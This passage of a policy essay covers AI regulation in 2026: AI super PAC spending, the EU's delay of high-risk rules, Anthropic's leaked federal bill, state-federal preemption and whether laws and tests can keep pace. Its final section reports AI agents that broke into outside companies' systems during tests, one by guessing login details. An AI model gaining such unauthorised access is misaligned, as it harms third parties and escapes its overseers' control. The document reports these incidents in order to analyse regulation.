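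The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one Democratic primary in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Bores lost in June. He told the Intercept that the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

After that the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and quoted a campaign finance researcher who thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising the same investigation, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and had $34 million left. The network had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a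 watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost. The super PACs also lost their most expensive general election race, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which itself got some of its money from the AI industry, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

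Larger figures in the press combine AI with cryptocurrency, whose super PACs pioneered this strategy. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' committees had spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. About $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto committees, so this result is weak evidence of how AI money alone performs.

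Win rates can also mislead, because a committee can improve its record by funding candidates who would win anyway. The main crypto network, Fairshake, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Democrats won control of Congress and many Republicans would have lost regardless, so the losses do not prove that AI money backfired. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also points to voters' opposition to data centres. But the networks depend partly on legislators' fear that opposing them will end their careers, which the Bores race probably strengthened and the November results probably weakened. Leading the Future still has money for the next primaries, where turnout is low and a large advertising budget matters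 more.

### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act is a test case for pressure on a law that has already passed. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps run a power grid. Under the original timetable, the duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

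The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. It also tightened the law by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, so frontier companies gained less from the delay than the manufacturers, banks and software firms that build AI into high-risk systems.

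Many companies and politicians had asked for a delay to the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, requested a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, wanted to pause the high-risk rules. Kraus reports that Sweden's prime minister had already called for a halt to the rollout, and that the Trump administration had lobbied against the Act. Trump had also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

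The official reason was that technical standards were not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these into detailed specifications. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and they were due in April 2025 but arrived late. Without them, companies would have to guess what compliance meant, which would be hardest for small companies with few lawyers. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates.

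Critics reply that the Commission gave in. In early July 2025 it said firmly that there would be no pause, then proposed one in November. It also had the power to write its own specifications if the standards were late. Company employees and consultants hold many of the seats on the standards committees, so the industry that wanted a delay was partly responsible for the late standards that justified it. These committees often take years to agree, so the lateness may not have been deliberate.

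The Commission's choice of which rules to delay gives its official reason some support. The companies had also asked for a pause on the general-purpose rules, but the Commission had a code of practice ready for those and kept to the timetable. It granted the delay where the technical case was strongest. However, Kraus notes that in the first half of 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, and missing technical standards cannot explain that decision. Most likely, pressure made the Commission willing to reopen the AI Act, and the late standards determined which part it reopened.

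### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

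Independent evaluators would check each company's models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The company could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates were among the draft's harshest critics. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill then before Congress, and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what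 counted as a safe model, so once state laws were gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

The draft's instructions to the court were also lopsided. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

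Hashim did find some improvements in Anthropic's draft over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. The two bills treated state laws in much the same way, except that Anthropic's draft added a clause to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it, and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws. He defended the courts' role as protection against abuse of a substantial power, and said the damage thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*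 that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, since President Trump had told federal agencies earlier that year to stop using its technology. A court could protect it from an arbitrary order, but that doesn't justify having the court weigh the harms on only one side. The appeal to California is also weaker than it sounds, because California uses those thresholds to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft made meeting them a condition for stopping a model in an emergency.

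In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes, presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and making its override of state laws too broad. He also said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, whereas he had read every word of SB 1047 twice. This makes it less likely that he deliberately planned to weaken regulation. It also means that Anthropic gave Congress a template for its own regulation that its chief executive had not read.

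### Are safety proposals themselves a form of capture?

David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March 2026 and still advises the president, accuses the leading AI companies of seeking rules that serve their own interests. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In November, according to Axios, he called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture".

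The suspicion crosses party lines. Noah (2026) supports regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Some critics of Amodei's December post thought his real aim was to suppress open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, because they threaten Anthropic's business (华尔街见闻).

It is easier to estimate whom a proposed rule would burden than to tell why AI companies proposed it. If they want to shut out rivals, the rule is likely to burden new entrants more than the companies proposing it.

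| Provision | Effect on leading companies | Effect on smaller or later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Slows whoever is ahead | Little, until they catch up |
| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | A small share of their budget | Expensive, unless small companies are exempt |
| A duty to be able to shut a model down | Manageable if it runs on their own servers | Almost impossible for open models after release |
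| A high bar for blocking a model | Protects them | Protects them too, if the law covers them |
| An antitrust exemption for a slowdown | Lets them set the pace together | Could exclude them from the agreement |
| Liability for harm | They have a lot to lose | A company with few assets can go bankrupt instead |

By this test, the charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals and not others. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a poor way to keep competitors out, because it would fall mainly on companies like Anthropic and give rivals time to catch up. Whether mandatory testing would keep competitors out is less clear, and depends largely on who is exempt. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most start-ups. Such an exemption also does more to reduce suspicion of capture than a company's assurances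 do.

The critics' case is strongest for open models. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, or monitor how they use them, so rules that require either would favour companies that keep their weights private. Such rules do have a safety reason, because safeguards that a user can remove do not stop misuse. Anthropic would still benefit from them, and legislators should ask for evidence that a particular open model is dangerous before accepting a rule that bans it.

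The leaked draft does not fit Sacks's version. Its most criticised terms made audits easy and blocking difficult, which would help nearly every developer, large or small. Cimino also said the draft preserved liability under state common law, whereas Sacks feared that an approval process would replace it. If the draft was an example of capture, it was the kind that makes rules too weak.

Sacks's preference for relying on product liability has a similar problem. It would spare entrants the cost of approval, but it works only after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Companies that oppose new rules also have money at stake, as the donors to Leading the Future do. The argument that regulation serves Anthropic's interests is therefore incomplete without an account of who benefits from a lack of regulation.

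### What research can show about influence

Lobbying records and campaign accounts show how much companies spend, but not what they get for it. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most of the issues, policy did not change over four years. That favours whoever prefers the status quo. Few binding federal rules exist for frontier AI, so there it often favours companies that want to avoid regulation. The weak link does not show that money is useless, because companies tend to spend most when they expect to lose, and opponents often spend heavily in reply.

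Company influence is hardest to detect before a bill exists. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and the experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of regulatory capture. Interviews can show what informed people have noticed or suspect, but nobody can count the bills that legislators never wrote because a company had persuaded them the subject was too technical.

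Comparing successive drafts of a law gives better evidence. If a company proposes an unusual clause and the clause appears in the next version, the company probably affected the text. Researchers can do this for SB 1047 because Anthropic's letter was public, but they cannot tell whether the legislature would have made a similar change anyway, or whether the change left the public worse off. The comparison is possible for Anthropic's federal draft only because somebody leaked the draft.

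## Do many different rules make AI less safe?

Anthropic circulated a federal bill in 2026 and, after critics attacked it, promised to rewrite the part that would have overridden state laws. American politicians have been divided since 2025 over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters say that companies cannot work under a different AI law in every state. Such differences in rules, called regulatory fragmentation, also occur between countries and between agencies.

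Different rules make AI less safe if they leave a danger that no authority covers, or if a company cannot obey one without breaking another. They can also let a company settle wherever the rules are weakest, or take up the time of people who would otherwise be testing models. Extra paperwork costs a company money, but that alone does not make its models more dangerous. Different rules can also make AI safer, because governments can try different approaches, one can act when another will not, and companies sometimes apply the strictest rule everywhere.

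### States, countries and agencies

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and by June 2026 Illinois had a frontier safety law too.

A company cannot easily escape these laws by moving its head office. The New York law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so avoiding it would mean giving up customers in New York. State laws also provide some protection while Congress does nothing. But a state has little access to classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, and it has to compete with AI companies for the few people who can test a frontier model.

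Differences between countries are harder to remove, because no legislature has authority over all of them. A company that dislikes one country's rules can release its model there late or not at all. It may also find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This is most likely when the company cannot split its product by market. A developer that has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe will also have tested the model it sells in Texas, though filing a form with a European regulator has no effect on people in Texas.

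There are some early signs of such an effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter of Europe's new code of practice for AI developers might shape expectations around the world. Later that year, METR (2025) produced a document that links sections of a safety framework to specific measures in the code. This makes it easier for a company to start from the European text, but it does not show that the code has changed how companies behave outside Europe.

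Overlapping agencies can cause trouble even under a single law. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue them. Either office may pass the reports to the federal government, though neither has to. If three companies in two states each reported a similar failure, it is possible that no official would see all three. But a second agency can act when the first is short of staff or too close to the industry.

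The federal government has been adding to the overlap. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. New York's law takes effect the next day.

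### One developer under three sets of rules

An American company with annual revenue of $50 billion that sells a frontier model in California, New York and the European Union has to follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In New York, it will have to follow the RAISE Act as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026).

In Europe, the AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains in detail how to meet these duties. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, the code is voluntary, and a company may show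 in other ways that it complies with the Act. The table assumes that the company has signed the code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Generally more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | No minimum revenue |
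| Documents | Public safety framework, a report with each new model, and a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years | Safety framework, a full report on each model for the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where needed for safety |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
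| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

None of these duties forbids something that another requires, so the company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. Suppose thieves copy its model's weights and use the model in a crime that kills someone. New York allows 72 hours for a report, the European code allows five days for the theft and ten for the death, and California allows 15 days. If the company tells all three authorities within 72 hours, it meets every deadline, unless more lives are at imminent risk.

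California requires an incident report to include little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The European code also requires the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and, later, an analysis of the cause. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A report detailed enough for Europe would probably satisfy both states, though the company would still have to submit it three times.

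California and New York impose many of the same duties. New York's list of what a safety framework must cover follows California's almost word for word. The law firm Davis Polk advises developers to reuse the procedures they set up for California. New York mainly adds the disclosure statement, which names the company's owners, and a fee that covers a share of the new office's costs. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's Act has no such section.

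The rules come closest to a real conflict over secrecy. California and New York both let companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. The European code requires companies to give the AI Office an unredacted report, which can include new training techniques and changes that make a model's reasoning harder to read. American officials might not want an American company to send such information abroad. The code avoids a direct clash by allowing redactions that national security law requires. For now, the AI Office is entitled to a fuller account of an American company's model than California or New York is.

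Some of the difficulty comes from vague wording. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, warned in 2025 that the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents were unclear, and that its rules on internal responsibility might not fit how companies already work. Companies would have these problems even if the European rules were the only ones.

The rules differ most in the size of their penalties. For this company, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California would be 0.002% of its revenue, like $1 to a person who earns $50,000. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the state fines alone seem very unlikely to persuade the company to delay a valuable model.

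### What both states leave out

The gaps that New York's and California's laws share are a bigger problem for the public than the overlap between the laws is for companies. If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody has yet died or been injured, neither state's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers the theft by itself, so the company would not have to report it. The European code would require a report within five days. New York might have closed this gap if it had written its own definition.

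Both laws also depend heavily on revenue. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold while earning much less than $500 million a year. It would have to publish a basic report about each model it released and report serious incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

A single national law could close such gaps or repeat them. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, released by two members of Congress in June 2026, would have counted any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. But it defined a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded company without customers would not have been covered.

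The draft borrowed heavily from California, including the 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds and the numbers for casualties and damage that define a catastrophe. Supporters of state experiments can cite this as evidence that other legislators learn from them, although legislators copied the wording before anyone knew how well it worked.

Making state laws more alike can weaken them, as happened in New York. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it that December after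 legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendments brought the law close to California's, dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

New York did keep a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and the new office can write further rules on reporting. In May 2026 a senator introduced New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), which would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Minimum standards matter because both states can fine a large company that breaks its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible.

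New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The verifier would see unredacted documents and publish a summary, and its pay could not depend on the result. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier with no financial link to it, and after that only a state-accredited one. Anthropic's leaked federal draft, by contrast, would have let evaluators certify themselves.

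### Costs and effects

No one has yet measured whether any of these laws has made AI safer, and the laws are too new for anyone to do so. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Incident reports are confidential. California's first public summary of them is due in January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Even when the summaries appear, a rise in reported incidents could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that companies were reporting more honestly.

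There also seems to be no reliable public figure for the cost of following several frontier AI laws at once. Davis Polk compares the two state laws point by point but does not estimate what the differences cost. New York's fees will show what its regulator spends, but not what companies spend on lawyers and staff.

Safety researchers' time is probably a better measure of the harm than money. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and releases four major models a year. If complying with each of three sets of rules occupies five researchers for a month per model, compliance uses 2.5% of the team's time. If one report serves all three, the share falls to about 0.8%. The true loss is smaller, because some of that time goes into tests the company should run anyway.

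On these invented numbers, duplication is wasteful but not dangerous for a large company. The burden would be heavier if ten more states passed laws with different definitions, or if a small company came under the full duties. Current laws mostly spare small companies the full duties by setting revenue thresholds, but those thresholds also exempt well-funded newcomers that have little revenue.

### The fight over preemption

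The first attempt to override state AI laws would have put nothing in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators from both parties had objected that states would lose protections for children, consumers and artists while Congress had no federal law ready.

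President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the order he warned of "50 discordant" state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

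Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, federal law would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Federally licensed auditors would have checked compliance.

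According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would have enforced the new federal standards. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states.

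In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members of both parties introduced a narrower bill, the original FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Its sponsors said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state regulations and give developers clear rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

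By then, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and employees had publicly voiced their fears. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted Congress to set strong minimum requirements and let states go further.

### The bills of December 2026

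By early December, three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The summer's incidents and the Democratic victory in the midterms probably both contributed, though nobody can say how much.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and how much the government decides in advance.

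| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding safety standards, with power to block a release |
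| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

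The obstacle is time, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once. The bill has moved quickly so far. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced an outline from the same three sponsors on 19 November, and the draft followed about two weeks later. But the bill has only one Republican sponsor, and it would need far more Republican support to pass the Senate and avoid a veto. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined her revised version.

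### One national rule or a national floor

A single national rule makes good sense for frontier AI. A model released in one state is available in the other 49 within seconds, so a disaster would not be confined to one state. The federal government has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It can also put scarce experts in one place. One agency with 50 people who can properly evaluate a frontier model would find more problems than ten state offices with five each.

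One strong rule could also be safer than several weak ones. The June draft had larger fines than California's or New York's law, a broader definition of an incident, and mandatory audits by licensed organisations. Someone who cared only about safety could reasonably have accepted three years of preemption in exchange, as long as Congress did not weaken the draft before passing it.

However, that person would also have had to trust the draft's standard for acceptable risk. Auditors would have assessed whether a developer had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. A company that expected its model to cure diseases or earn a trillion dollars could have argued that even a substantial chance of catastrophe was acceptable. During the three years, states probably could not have responded with a stricter test or New York's proposed yearly verification.

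One argument for a floor is that the first federal law will probably contain mistakes like this. States can add to a floor that is too low, but if Congress sets a ceiling too low, everyone has to wait for Congress to change it. States have been faster so far. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later, while Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law as of December 2026. A floor also protects people if a later administration stops enforcing the federal rules.

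Under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow whatever duties the states add, including badly written or conflicting ones. Congress could override the particular clauses that make it impossible to obey two laws at once. California's and New York's laws conflict little now, so a general ban on stronger state laws would give up a lot of protection to solve a small problem. That trade-off could change if many states passed incompatible laws, or if a federal regulator proved that it could keep its own rules strict and current.

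Neither approach would unify the rules across countries. A developer that sold in Europe would still have to follow the AI Act, including its tests, even if the American ceiling were weak. European rules therefore limit the damage that a bad federal law could do, but only for models that companies choose to sell there.

Governments can also remove duplicate requirements without overriding each other's laws. SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. The RAISE Act has a similar clause, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Davis Polk noted in 2026 that no suitable federal standard existed. Both states would accept a guidance document as well as a law, so a federal agency could provide one without waiting for Congress. To satisfy both states, the guidance would need a reporting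 deadline of about 72 hours. If the federal government later weakened it, the two states would have to withdraw their recognition, and their own deadlines would apply again.

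## Can laws and safety tests keep up with AI development?

Even a single, well-drafted set of rules would do little good if it were written for the models of three years earlier. Technology often changes faster than laws and regulators do, which scholars call the pacing problem. Taylor & Francis' *What's stopping AI regulation?*, a guide for policymakers, cites two responses that Devyani Pande and Araz Taeihagh suggested after studying autonomous systems in Singapore. Governments can slow innovation or help the legal system produce rules sooner. The guide treats slowing innovation as impractical in most cases because countries compete.

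In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2020, a legislator proposing rules for AI agents that hack other companies during tests would have had no examples to cite. By late 2026 there were several, but Anthropic alone had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

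Faster legislation eases the pacing problem but can make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because legislators who act early know less about what will go wrong.

### How many models fit into one law

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, an average of 12 weeks apart. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved, so the table below also uses METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

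| Stage of law-making | Time | New models, at one every 12 weeks | Growth in task length, at one doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to enforcement powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | 63 months | 23 | About 500-fold |
| SAFE AI Act, from becoming law to the start of most measures | 18 months | 6 | 6-fold |
| California, from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | 15 months | 5 | 4-fold |
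| EU Digital Omnibus, from proposal to taking effect | 8 months | 3 | 2-fold |
| FRONTIER Act, from discussion draft to introduced bill | 7 weeks | Less than 1 | 17% |

The first row shows how many models a law that slow would span at the recent pace of releases. The actual number was lower because companies released models less often in 2021. The Commission's original proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and agreed on them in December 2023. Even counting from that agreement, there are 32 months before anyone could enforce them.

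Legislators sometimes work quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. But introducing a bill is easier than passing it, and more than four months later the act was still not law.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures could start after a company has built an automated AI researcher. If Congress passed the draft in early December 2026, those measures would start in June 2028. Pistillo quotes a frontier company's 2025 announcement that it could have "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Until June 2028, the government would have to rely on the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders.

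### Forecasts that were too low

A law that takes effect in 18 months has to suit the models of that time, so its drafters need some idea of what those models will do. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
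| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem (survey of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

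Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd found that their predictions for the next six months usually came true within 6 to 18 months. As a rough rule, legislators could treat what these leaders predict for the next six months as a reasonable guess at what a law that takes effect in 18 months will have to deal with.

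Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concern test results or revenue. Forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now were right. Forecasters also did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of forecasts for a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where models scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast. Events the following summer showed that this error mattered more for safety than one about mathematics.

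### What speed does to testing

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, which gave testers time to look for problems. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation speeds up existing tests but helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of.

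Tests also become too easy as models improve. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one, and somebody has to write a harder test. Safety tests have the same problem, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Slower laboratory trials may finish only after newer models have come out.

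Rules that require tests before release also give no protection during the months when only a company's staff and its other AI agents are using a model. Pistillo points out that some models may stay inside a company permanently, and that companies can use their most capable models to design and train the next ones. If a company today kept a model to itself for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the model could help build two successors before the required tests took place.

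### Models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

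OpenAI disclosed its incident 12 days before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market or into service, and it exempts "research, testing or development activity" before that point. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX. These tests did end up in real-world conditions, though presumably the companies had not planned that.

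*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports a disagreement over whether the EU's AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said that the Act clearly does not apply to testing and "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays both sets of remarks and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

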